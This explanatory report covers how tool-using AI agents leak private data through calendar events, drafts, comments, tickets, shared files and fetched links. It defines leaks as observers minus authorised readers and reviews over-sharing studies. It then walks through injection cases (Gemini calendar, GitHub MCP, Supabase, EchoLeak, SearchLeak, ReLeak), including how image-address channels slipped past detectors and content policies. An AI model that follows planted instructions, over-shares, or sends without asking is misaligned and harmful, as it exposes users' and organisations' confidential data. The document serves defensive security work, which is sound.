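# Ordinary write actions as data leaks in tool-using AI agents: finding, specifying and testing who can see each output

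## How an agent's ordinary action can reveal private data

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser, and reading their results. People use agents to answer mail, arrange meetings, update customer records and edit shared files. These tasks usually require access to private data, and many end with the agent writing text somewhere. If the agent writes private data where someone who should not know it can read it, the agent has leaked the data, even if the user asked for the action.

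Security researchers study leaks in which an attacker tricks an agent into giving data away, while privacy researchers study leaks in which an agent discloses too much with no attacker present. The security problem is far from settled. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop in which the model reasons about its goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until it has finished the task (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026, *Agents That Know Too Much*). The action is usually a tool call. The application around the model supplies a description of each tool and the arguments it accepts. The model responds with a structured request that contains the tool's name and a value for each argument. The application then runs the call and adds the result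 to the model's context, the text the model works from at the next step.

An agent's context grows with every round. When the agent creates a calendar event, its context may already hold the user's request, half a dozen emails and a file of notes, and the model draws on all of it to write the event's title and description. A basic loop doesn't record who is allowed to see each sentence. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that with a chatbot, a developer could enforce privacy in one place, the final answer. An agent can disclose data earlier, in a database query, a tool's arguments or a note to its own memory, and the user may never see those steps.

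### Reading, writing and sending

Reading brings data into an agent's context, writing creates or changes something outside it, and sending delivers something to another party. Saving a draft or fetching a web page can expose private data, just as sending a message can.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, treat the relevant properties as separate. Under the standard, a tool's author can declare whether the tool is read-only, meaning that it changes nothing in its environment. The author can also declare whether the tool is "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside entities. Any combination of the two is possible:

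| | Closed system | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes nothing** | Searching the user's own mailbox | Fetching a web page, whose operator receives the requested address |
| **Changes something** | Saving an event on a company calendar, where colleagues can read it | Emailing a supplier |

An agent can leak private data by fetching a web address, because it may have written the data into the address, which the server receives. Loading an image can leak data in the same way.

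Neither declaration identifies the people who can see the result. A company's document store may count as a closed system and still have four hundred readers. The maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean outside the corporate network or outside the local machine, depending on where the software runs. They call the declarations hints because a dishonest tool author can declare anything. A reviewer therefore has to find out who can see the content in each channel, meaning each route by which content from the agent becomes available to someone or something else.

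### A meeting with private notes in its description

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her agent to book a half-hour meeting with her colleague Ben and a supplier's employee, Carla, to discuss renewing a contract. The agent searches the manager's mail, finds her negotiating notes and creates the event. In the description, it summarises the background, including the highest price her company will pay. The manager might have found that summary useful, but all attendees can read the description, so Carla can now see the company's limit.

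Carla may not be the only reader. According to Google's developer documentation, an invitation puts a copy of the event on each attendee's calendar, and the attendee's own sharing settings determine who else can see that copy. If someone with a private calendar invites someone with a public one and leaves the event at its default visibility, the whole event appears on the public calendar. The manager did not choose those readers and could not identify them from her own calendar settings.

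The same tool call can also send email. Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event* explains that guests who do not use Google Calendar get an email that updates their own calendar. The audience can also vary by field within one event. Software can attach hidden data to an event, and Google's *Extended properties* distinguishes "shared" data, which all attendees can see and edit, from "private" data, which stays on one attendee's copy. A single list of observers for the whole calendar tool would miss these differences.

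Two sets of people describe the problem. The *observers* of a channel are the people and systems that can in fact obtain what passes through it. The *authorised readers* of a piece of data are those who may know it. Call the observers of the description $O$ and the authorised readers of the price limit $A$. Then the leak is the difference between them:

$$O \setminus A$$

Here $A$ contains the manager, Ben and, say, the finance director who set the limit. $O$ contains the manager, Ben, Carla and anyone else who can open a copy of the event. The difference $O \setminus A$ contains Carla and anyone else who can see the event but should not know the price. The finance director is in $A$ but cannot see the event, which harms nobody. Carla is allowed to know the time of the meeting, so the same event leaks the price but not the time.

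Carla counts as an observer whether or not she opens the description. The manager can fix the leak by leaving out the price or by keeping her notes in a separate event with no guests. She could also decide that Carla is allowed to know the price, which changes $A$ but not the event.

The agent in this story acted within its permissions, which allowed it to read the notes and create events. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that a model's legitimate access to information does not authorise it to send that information to every destination or for every purpose. Ordinary tool permissions control whether an agent may call a tool, but not which values it may put into the call.

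### Over-sharing

The purchasing manager's agent over-shared, meaning it disclosed more than the task needed, even though no attacker was involved. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) gives another example, in which an assistant drafting an email to a man's current manager mentions that he is talking to other companies about a new job.

In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) measured how often models include unnecessary private details in tool calls. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and marked in advance which details the tool needed. They gave the requests to three models, once with a standard prompt and once with explicit instructions to minimise private data. The share of tool calls containing at least one unnecessary private detail fell from 81.5% under the standard prompt to 36.0% with the privacy instructions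 for GPT-4o, from 87.5% to 50.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama-3.3-70B.

The models date from 2024, and Li and Xu chose tasks that invite the mistake, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in daily use. They also apply a strict standard of necessity. All three models put the therapist's name in the title of a couples-counselling appointment, and Li and Xu count that as over-sharing because the calendar service works just as well with "Appointment". A user who wants to see in her own calendar where to go might disagree. Li and Xu are concerned with the company that runs the calendar, which can read the title even when the event has no guests. Still, an instruction in the prompt seems to be a weak safeguard by itself.

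Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, offer newer evidence and a formal definition. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email the payment date and amount from a transaction record to an auditor. The tool that reads the file returns the whole record, and the agent forwards the card number and security code along with the two requested items. Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

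$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

where $D_{total}$ is everything the agent retrieved, $D_{trans}$ is the part of it that reached a third party, $D_{int}$ is what the user explicitly meant to share and $D_{nec}$ is what the task could not do without. For the auditor, $D_{int}$ is the date and the amount, so the card number and security code remain in $D_{OE}$.

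This formula identifies the data a task doesn't need, whereas $O \setminus A$ identifies the observers who aren't allowed to see a given piece of data. The two can give different results. If the purchasing manager's agent had invited only Ben, the price limit would still have been more than the booking required, but Ben was allowed to know it. Leaving the limit out would be good practice in that case, though including it would not have leaked it.

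Lin and colleagues ran five agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with the same underlying model and the same tools. They tried up to five requests on each path from a tool that retrieves data to a tool that exposes it. Of the 2,337 paths that the agents completed at least once, 759 (32.48%) produced over-exposure in at least one attempt. The rate per request was 26.31%, ranging from 11.67% for Claude Code to 33.60% for Codex. Since the model was the same, those differences come from the software around it, for instance from how much retrieved text an agent keeps and passes on. The requests were synthetic and aimed at risky paths, and a panel of language models judged which fields were unnecessary, so the rates do not carry over directly to ordinary users.

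### Indirect prompt injection

The other cause is an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake and colleagues introduced the name in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the usual arrangement: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that acts for the user, and an outside source the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the outside source but has no authority over the agent.

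The attack works because many applications put the developer's instructions and other people's text into a single stream of natural language. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) finds no reliable mechanism in these applications for keeping the two separate. A planted instruction can make a chatbot give a bad answer, and it can also make an agent use its tools.

A planted instruction in one of the emails could also have caused the agent to put the price limit in the description of the purchasing manager's meeting. The event would have looked the same, and the same people could have read it. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of leak through calendar events against Google's Gemini assistant.

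Comparing observers with authorised readers before the agent saves the event would stop the leak in both cases, because the check does not depend on why the price is there. A filter for planted instructions would miss cases where the agent over-shares unprompted, and a prompt asking the agent to be discreet may be overridden by an attacker's instructions. The comparison mainly requires accurate lists of observers and authorised readers (engineers call the second list a readers label). It does not prevent the agent from following an injected instruction to delete files or give the user false information.

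### The lethal trifecta and MITRE's definition

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the best-known account of when an agent is open to data theft. Simon Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In June 2025 he listed three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
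- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, collecting the private data and sending it out through external communication. Willison defines external communication broadly. It includes any tool that can make a web request, whether to call another service or load an image, and any tool that can give the user a link to click. He named more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws since 2023, and noted that vendors had mostly fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. He was sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version succeeds. He advised people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities at once.

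The trifecta applies to a whole session. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of an email search tool, whose danger depends on what else the agent can do. They add that users routinely combine tools from several suppliers. Reviewing each tool alone will miss the risks that come from combining them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. Meta's version of the third property is "change state or communicate externally", which covers every write action, including those that appear to stay inside the user's own systems. For an email agent, Meta suggests several remedies, including letting it send new messages only to trusted recipients, which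 limits who can see them.

Both frameworks are about attacks, but over-sharing needs only private data and a channel with the wrong observers. The purchasing manager's agent could have leaked the price without reading any untrusted content. Meta lists agent mistakes among the problems that its Rule of Two does not solve, so an agent can satisfy the rule and still put the wrong notes in a meeting invitation.

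MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, lists the theft of data through an agent's tools in *ATLAS* (2026) as technique AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". An adversary places sensitive information in the input of a tool that can write, which moves the information to a location the adversary controls "as part of a seemingly legitimate action". The entry's examples include sending email, creating or modifying documents, updating customer records, and generating images or video. The tool may be an ordinary one that the adversary reaches through prompt injection, or it may itself be malicious. MITRE added the entry in September 2025 and now grades it "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

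The definition is too narrow for a reviewer because it covers only locations that the adversary controls, such as an inbox, a document or a server. Permission to read is enough. An attacker who can open a shared customer record learns as much from it as one who owns the database.

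## Events, drafts, comments and shared files: who can read what is saved

An agent has to name the recipients in the tool call when it sends an email, but it often names nobody when it saves an event, a draft or a comment, because the calendar, mailbox or project already has readers. People who gain access later can usually read the saved item too. To list everyone who can read it, a reviewer has to check the settings of the place where the agent saves it as well as the arguments of the call.

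### Calendar events

If the owner of a Google calendar has never shared it, only the owner can see an event with no guests, according to Google's *Change the visibility of events or tasks on your calendar*. At work, more people may be able to see the event, because an administrator chooses the default for everyone who has not changed their own settings. The administrator can choose to share nothing, only free/busy times, or all information within the organisation. If the default is to share all information, any colleague can read the descriptions of the purchasing manager's events unless she changes her settings or marks the events private.

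Outlook starts with narrower access. The whole organisation is always on the list of people who share a user's primary calendar, but by default colleagues see only when the user is free or busy. The owner can remove that access or extend it. One intermediate level shows colleagues only the titles and locations of non-private events, so they could read a price limit in a meeting's title but not in its description.

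Each event also has a visibility setting of its own. Google and a companion page, Google's *Share your calendar*, describe how it combines with the access that the owner has given to other people:

| Access to the calendar | Default event | Public event | Private event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free/busy only | "Busy" | All details | "Busy" |
| See event details | All details | All details | "Busy" |
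| Make changes, private events as free/busy | All details | All details | "Busy", or nothing if the event does not block time |
| Make changes and see event details | All details | All details | All details |

The "public" setting needs particular attention because it shows event details even to people whom the owner has restricted to free/busy times. The "private" setting is less reliable than it sounds. Google's developer reference, *Events*, says that only attendees may view a private event's details, but according to the table, some people who can edit the calendar can see them too. Google also warns that people can find all details of events on a public calendar whatever the visibility setting, which is hard to reconcile with either description. A reviewer should open a test event from a second account before relying on the private setting.

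Google lets super administrators, and administrators with permission to manage calendars, read all event details in everyone's calendar, regardless of the owners' sharing settings. These administrators belong in the list of observers, although many organisations will also count them as authorised readers of ordinary business data.

### Guests, rooms and later readers

Booking a meeting room can widen an event's audience, just as inviting a guest with a shared calendar can. The room has its own calendar, and if the event has default visibility, Google shows the event's details to people with access to that calendar. If the purchasing manager's agent books a room for the meeting with Ben and Carla, a colleague looking for a free room could come across the company's price limit.

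Let $G$ be the guests and $M$ the administrators who can open any calendar. Let $C$ be the set of calendars that hold a copy of the event, including the organiser's and the room's, and let $R(c,v)$ be the people who can read the description on calendar $c$ when the event has visibility $v$. The observers of the description are then

$$O = G \cup M \cup \bigcup_{c \in C} R(c,v)$$

The agent may be able to look up the settings of its own user's calendar, but usually not Carla's. For an outside guest and an event with default visibility, it is safest to assume that $R$ could include anyone. Marking the event private should shrink $R$ on every calendar, but guests can control how the event appears on their own calendars, and Carla stays in $G$ either way. A company's limit on outside sharing doesn't remove her either. Google notes that an outsider invited to a meeting can still find information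 about it.

The observers can also change after the agent has finished. By default, Google Calendar lets guests invite others and see the guest list but not edit the event, and each permission is a separate setting. Carla could add her sales director next week, and he would see the description that the agent wrote today. If an administrator raises the default level of internal sharing, the change also applies to existing calendars, unless their owners have customised their settings. In Outlook, the owner can appoint a delegate to manage the calendar, and the delegate can share it with others.

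An event's description should be checked before the agent saves it, because taking access away afterwards is harder. Google warns that outsiders who have already synchronised events to a phone might still see details that the administrator has since restricted, until someone wipes and resynchronises the phone. People with access to event details can also subscribe to email alerts about new and changed events. Deleting an event does not fully remove its details, since its title, location and other details stay available on the organiser's calendar so that the organiser can restore it.

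Text that only the user needs is safer in a separate, unshared calendar than in a private event on a shared one. Microsoft warns in *Options for sharing and delegating folders in Outlook for Mac* that people who share a calendar could view its private events with other software, and advises users to keep private items in a calendar that they don't share.

### The Gemini calendar case

Researchers at Miggo, an application security company, showed how an attacker could use these sharing rules. Their report, *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, describes how they made Google's Gemini assistant copy a user's private meetings into a new calendar event. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) dates the report to 19 January 2026.

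Gemini answers questions about a user's schedule by reading the events on their calendar, including titles, times, attendees and descriptions. Anyone who sends the user an invitation can therefore write text that Gemini may read. Researchers sent a test user an invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question about whether they were free on a particular day. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, including the planted one, and followed the instructions.

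Gemini summarised all of the user's meetings on one day, including private ones, created a new event and wrote the summary in its description. The user had asked whether she was free, and Gemini told her that the time slot was free. This was a normal answer, so she had no reason to suspect that Gemini had also written something. She could have found the new event only by looking at her calendar.

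News reports disagree about how the attacker could read the new event. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites to steal* reports that Gemini added the attacker to it. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports that the text was visible to "event participants". Miggo's own account mentions no added guest and states that the event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes that sentence in full. The attacker therefore read the event through the calendar's sharing settings.

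A check of the guest list would have missed the leak Miggo describes, because the attacker's access came from the calendar on which Gemini saved the event. Such a check could have caught an unfamiliar address if Gemini had invited the attacker.

Miggo doesn't specify the configurations or estimate how many organisations use them. Google's documentation suggests the most likely one, in which the administrator shares all event information internally and the attacker is a colleague or has taken over a colleague's account. An outsider could also have read the event if the user had shared her calendar's details outside the company. Someone limited to free/busy times would have learned only that the user was busy. The same flaw could thus expose a whole day's meetings or almost nothing, depending on the sharing settings.

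Marking the original meetings private did not protect their content, because Google Calendar applies that setting to a single event and Gemini copied the content into another event with its own visibility. Anyone who could read the second event could learn about the meetings, even if they were not entitled to.

Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw, and Android Authority reported that the company had added new protections against this type of attack. Google was already using a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, and it had modified Gemini after researchers at SafeBreach, another security company, used calendar invitations to make the assistant control smart-home devices. Miggo's instructions got past the detector because they looked like a request a user might plausibly make.

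Miggo doesn't describe what Google changed. Google may have improved its detection of planted instructions, which would not fix over-sharing, or it may have restricted what Gemini writes into events. Miggo recommends controls that track where data came from while the assistant runs, though it sells security products and has an interest in that conclusion. Administrators can reduce the exposure by setting internal sharing to free/busy, but this makes colleagues' calendars less informative.

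### Drafts

Even before an agent's draft is sent, other people with access to the mailbox may be able to read it. Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email* defines a Gmail delegate as someone who can read, send and delete emails in another person's account. A personal account can have up to 10 delegates and a work or school account up to 1,000. An organisation can also make a group the delegate of one mailbox, and Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account* gives a sales department as an example. A new member of the department would presumably gain access without the mailbox's owner doing anything.

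That description of delegates refers to emails in general, so a reviewer should assume that delegates can read drafts too unless a test shows otherwise. Outlook users can also share individual mail folders. As with private calendar events, Microsoft warns that people with access to a shared folder could use other software to view private messages in it.

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent drafts a reply to Carla and puts a reminder of the price limit at the top for the manager to delete. The manager's assistant, who has delegate access to her mailbox, can read the reminder and can also send the draft to Carla with the reminder still in it. Before saving a draft, the agent should therefore check that everyone with access to the mailbox may read the text, and that the addressees may too, since someone could send it. The agent should put a reminder for the manager in its chat with her, where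 neither Carla nor the assistant will see it.

Miggo's demonstration used a calendar event, and two others from 2025 used a pull request and a support ticket. None involved a draft, so the case for caution about drafts is based on how shared mailboxes work.

### Comments and pull requests

Software teams keep a project's files and their history in a repository. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting repositories, people report problems in "issues", discuss them in comments and propose changes to the files in "pull requests". Everyone with access to the repository can read a comment, though the person who asked the agent to write it may have only one colleague in mind. If the repository is public, anyone on the internet can read it. Access to a private repository is limited to people the owner has admitted, but those who join later can also read the old discussions.

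Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an agent can copy data from a private repository to a public one. The security company's researchers used GitHub's official Model Context Protocol connector, which lets an agent read and write repositories. They set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, and the researchers opened one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

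The agent followed instructions in the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request in the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private repositories, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary. A team that reviewed only the text its agent posts in issue threads would have missed the leak, because it happened in the pull request. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs found that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

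Invariant Labs called this a critical vulnerability but said GitHub's connector contained no faulty code. The connector read files and opened a pull request, as it should, and the user had permission to do both. The leak happened because the agent did both in one session with a stranger's text in its context. The researchers argued that GitHub could not fix this by patching the connector.

They proposed giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and published a rule limiting each session to one repository. The rule compares the owner and repository named in each call with those in earlier calls, and stops the agent if they differ. It would have stopped the agent in the demonstration from reading a private repository after opening the public repository's issues. The rule is easy to enforce because it ignores the content of the calls, but it also blocks harmless work, such as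 copying a function between two private repositories with the same readers. It covers only repository tools, so data from the user's other tools needs a separate rule.

In August 2025 GitHub (2025) added a narrower safeguard. When a tool call involves a public repository, GitHub's hosted connector now scans the call for secrets such as access credentials, free of charge. Credentials are a sensible target because a thief can use them at once and many have a recognisable format. Such a scanner would probably have missed the salary and the plan to emigrate, which look like ordinary text.

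### Tickets and database records

Both the customer who opened a support ticket and the company's staff can read it. The software usually stores tickets in a database next to records that the customer must not see, such as other customers' details. Many databases use row-level security, rules that determine which rows each user may read.

In 2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed how an agent can undo that separation. Its demonstration used Supabase, which provides databases to software developers. Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database with a privileged role that row-level security does not restrict, and one of the customers' messages contains instructions. According to Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for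 MCP Servers* (2025), the agent took private data from the database and wrote it back into a text field that the attacker could see.

Willison and Supabase seem to disagree about the cause. Willison reports that the agent's role bypasses all row-level security, while Supabase says that its connector does not bypass these protections, which "remain fully enforced". But Supabase concedes that the connector may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both accounts can be true. The database restricted the customer, who read only a field he was allowed to read, but not the agent, which copied data into that field from rows he couldn't read. As with the private meetings that Gemini summarised, the protection applied to the original record but not to the copy.

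Supabase knew of no customer who had suffered such a leak when it replied in September 2025. It had already tried to make the agent more resistant by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and by experimenting with models that flag dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk, but the company concluded that they were not enough on their own.

Supabase's other remedies limit what the agent can do. It recommends read-only mode by default, in which the agent queries the database as a user who cannot write and loses access to other tools that make changes. This would have stopped the agent from writing the data into the ticket, but the agent could still read private data and repeat it elsewhere, so Supabase still regards prompt injection as the main concern in that mode. Developers can also confine the agent to one project or switch off groups of tools.

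The company's strongest advice is to keep agents away from live customer data and connect them to test databases or anonymised copies instead. If the database contains nobody's real details, it hardly matters who can read what the agent writes. But the reply also acknowledges that many people who build software alone with AI tools, the group that most needs this advice, have no separate test database and so can't easily follow it.

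Neither remedy works for an agent that updates customer records, because it has to write to live data. The better approach is to restrict what it can read. If an agent answering a customer reads the database with that customer's permissions, it can't put another customer's details into the ticket, because it never receives them. Supabase planned restrictions of this kind at the time, including a connector that applies a project's existing row-level rules and access tokens limited to particular data. Staff who need the agent to compare several customers' records would still have to give it broader access, and someone would then have to check the fields that customers can see.

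### Shared files

Who can read a file usually depends on the folder it is in or on its own sharing setting. Common settings give access to named people, everyone in an organisation, or anyone with the link. If an agent reads a confidential file and saves a summary in a team folder, the whole team can read the summary, including people who join later, even though the original stays restricted. With link sharing, nobody can list the readers in advance, because anyone with the link can pass it on.

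Invariant Labs' demonstration is also the closest public case of a leak through files. The private data was in a file change proposed in a pull request, and anyone could read the repository.

Files can also reveal information through their names. Google allows up to 25 attachments on a calendar event, and anyone who can see the event's details can see the attachments' names. A file named after a planned redundancy or a takeover target reveals the most sensitive fact even to people who cannot open it. A builder can have the agent use neutral file names and save each new file in a folder whose readers are all allowed to see every source the agent used. Files and messages can also leak data when software loads a link inside them, regardless of who has permission to read them.

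### An inventory of saved items

A reviewer can start from the table below and replace the general entries with the settings of the agent's own accounts. Events have two rows because who can read the user's calendar and who can read the guests' copies depend on different people's settings.

| Action | Intended reader | Other observers | Setting that controls access | Public case | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
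| Save an event without guests | The user | Colleagues, delegates, administrators | Calendar sharing level and event visibility | Gemini, January 2026 | Free/busy sharing by default; an unshared calendar for private notes |
| Save an event with guests or a room | The guests | People who can see a guest's or the room's calendar; guests added later | Each guest's sharing; whether guests may invite others | None of the three demonstrations | Keep private details out of the event; stop guests from inviting others |
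| Save a draft | The user | Delegates and people who share the mail folder; the addressees once someone sends it | Mailbox delegation and folder sharing | None of the three demonstrations | Keep notes to the user out of the draft; check it against both audiences |
| Post a comment or open a pull request | Colleagues on the project | Everyone with access to the repository, or anyone at all if it is public | Repository visibility and membership | GitHub connector, May 2025 | Access to needed repositories only; one repository per session |
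| Update a ticket or customer record | Staff, or one customer | Anyone who can see that field | Row-level rules and the role the agent uses | Supabase connector, 2025 | Read-only mode where possible; otherwise read with the customer's permissions |
| Save or edit a shared file | The project team | Everyone with access to the folder; anyone with the link | Folder membership and link sharing | GitHub connector, May 2025 (files in a pull request) | A folder whose readers may see every source; neutral file names |

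## Links, images and previews: when fetching sends data

A web server can receive private data from a saved file without the access a person would need to read it. If the agent writes the data into a web address in the file, any program that requests that address sends the data to the server.

### Why a request is also a message

A web address names a server and then identifies an item on it, such as a page, an image or the results of a search. The requesting software sends the second part to the server, which uses it to find the item. Someone who types "divorce lawyer in Leeds" into a search engine usually sends those words as part of the address of the results page. Encryption hides them from the networks in between, but the search company can read them.

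The server receives the address before it replies, so the data arrive even if the reply is an error message or an invisible image. Many servers also log each request, so their operators can read the addresses later.

Fetching can leak data without an attacker. Suppose a purchasing manager asks her agent whether another supplier could do the job for less. To narrow the results, the agent adds her company's price limit to a web search, so the search company can read it. If the agent also types the limit into the search box on another supplier's website, that supplier can read it too. An attacker who plants an instruction can choose which server receives the data.

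### Who sends the request

Requests made by the agent's own fetching tool are the easiest to notice, because the address appears in a tool call. Other software may also request an address that the agent has only written in an answer, a message or a file.

| Sender | When the request goes out | Where a builder can check the address |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's fetching tool | While the agent is working | In the arguments of the tool call |
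| The user's browser or mail program | When it displays an answer or message that contains an image | In the text, before the program displays it |
| A preview service | When someone posts or views text that contains a link | In the text, before the agent posts it |
| A background process | After the agent has saved a file, perhaps with nobody present | In the file, before the agent saves it |

Many chat and document applications have a preview service that runs on the application's own servers. When someone posts a link, the service fetches the page and shows its title and a picture. That person may assume that nothing is fetched until a reader clicks the link. Browsers also load the images on a page automatically, without asking the user to approve each one.

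A builder who checks only the addresses the agent itself fetches will miss the other three senders, because in those cases the address is just part of some text and a different machine sends the request later.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, showed that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee an email, a flaw the group called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked. When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the outsider's email with other material and followed the instructions in it. It put private data into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's browser sent that data out when it automatically requested the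 image.

Several of Microsoft's defences should have prevented this. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but it missed an email that seemed to address its human recipient. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed some less common ways of writing them. The next defence, a content security policy listing the sites from which a browser may load a page's images, did keep the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly.

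The researchers got around that list by using Microsoft's own services. Some of the permitted sites would fetch outside content for a browser. One belonged to SharePoint, a file-sharing service, and worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another belonged to Teams, a chat application, and required nothing from the user. The browser contacted Microsoft, and a Microsoft server then sent the data to the attacker's server.

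The attacker could have received anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files. As far as Ravia knew, no administrator setting could have prevented this, so customers had to wait for Microsoft to fix it. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, notes that Aim Labs reported the flaw in January and that Microsoft had released a fix by 11 June. Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected.

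A year later, the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026), which describes an attack that used a similar route through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site and contained a request for Copilot. When the page opened, Copilot carried out the request, searching the victim's data and putting what it found into an image address.

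The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains why Microsoft's safeguards failed. Copilot converted image code in its answers into harmless text only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the conversion. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from whatever address it receives, so Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server. The browser's policy did not apply to that second request.

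The stolen data could have included emails, calendar entries and files. The Next Web considers login codes and password-reset links the most urgent targets, because they often still work for several minutes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and has no evidence that anyone exploited it. Varonis had to combine three weaknesses, and a builder can remove one of them by holding back images until the whole answer has been checked, though users would then see images slightly later.

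Varonis also advises companies to watch for unusual requests to Bing's image service. A company can see its employees' browsers contacting Bing, but Bing's request to the attacker never crosses the company's network.

### ReLeak and the document nobody opened

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team is now called Cato AI Labs because Cato Networks bought Aim Security in 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes the attacks as "zero-click" chains, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. Each begins with an email that the employee doesn't have to open. Copilot retrieves the email while answering an ordinary work question and follows the instructions planted in it, using the employee's access rights.

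The first chain again used an image address and Bing. The Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares the channel to SearchLeak's, except that SearchLeak needed a click. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, at least six weeks after Varonis published its findings. Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak had evidently not stopped Bing from passing data on.

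The second chain used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. In Cato's tests, Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Microsoft's background processes then retrieved the link, which sent the data to an outside server. According to Antipov, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

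The file's sharing settings did not protect the data. Even if Copilot had saved the document in a folder that only the employee could open, the attacker would still have received the data in the link, because the attacker did not need to read the file. A reviewer who lists the observers of a saved file therefore has to include the operator of every server that other software may contact when it opens the file.

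The browser's image policy did not apply either, because Microsoft's servers made the request. They made it after Copilot had finished, so a log of Copilot's tool calls would show the saved file but not the data leaving. The chat contained nothing suspicious for the employee to notice, and deleting the document the next morning would have been too late.

Storage services may open new files to index the text for search, draw a small preview image or scan for malware. Not all of this work requires following links, and a provider could run it on machines that cannot reach the outside internet. A builder who relies on someone else's storage service usually can't arrange that, but can remove outside links from files before the agent saves them, or keep only addresses that the agent copied unchanged from a source the user trusts. Removing links would make some reports less convenient to read.

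The same mechanism could expose data without an attacker. If the purchasing manager's agent saved a price comparison with links to searches on suppliers' sites, and those links contained her price limit, a background process that followed them would send the limit to the suppliers. ReLeak shows that Microsoft's processing did follow a link in at least some files. A builder has to test whether other storage services do the same.

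The third chain got past the network isolation of the environment in which Copilot runs code, although Microsoft's documentation ruled out outside traffic there.

Microsoft fixed the document flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November, according to Faisal (2026), *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The document flaw therefore remained open for roughly 12 to 15 weeks after Cato reported it. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers, and the evidence comes from its own tests. Cato sells AI security products, but Microsoft did fix all three flaws.

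Antipov reports that Cato's researchers also directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. If that makes such flaws easier to find, providers will have to close whole classes of channel, because repairing one Bing feature or one file type at a time will be too slow. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

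### A message to the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out office tasks, including sending messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent sent messages without asking when the user was the only recipient, and that users had no setting to change this.

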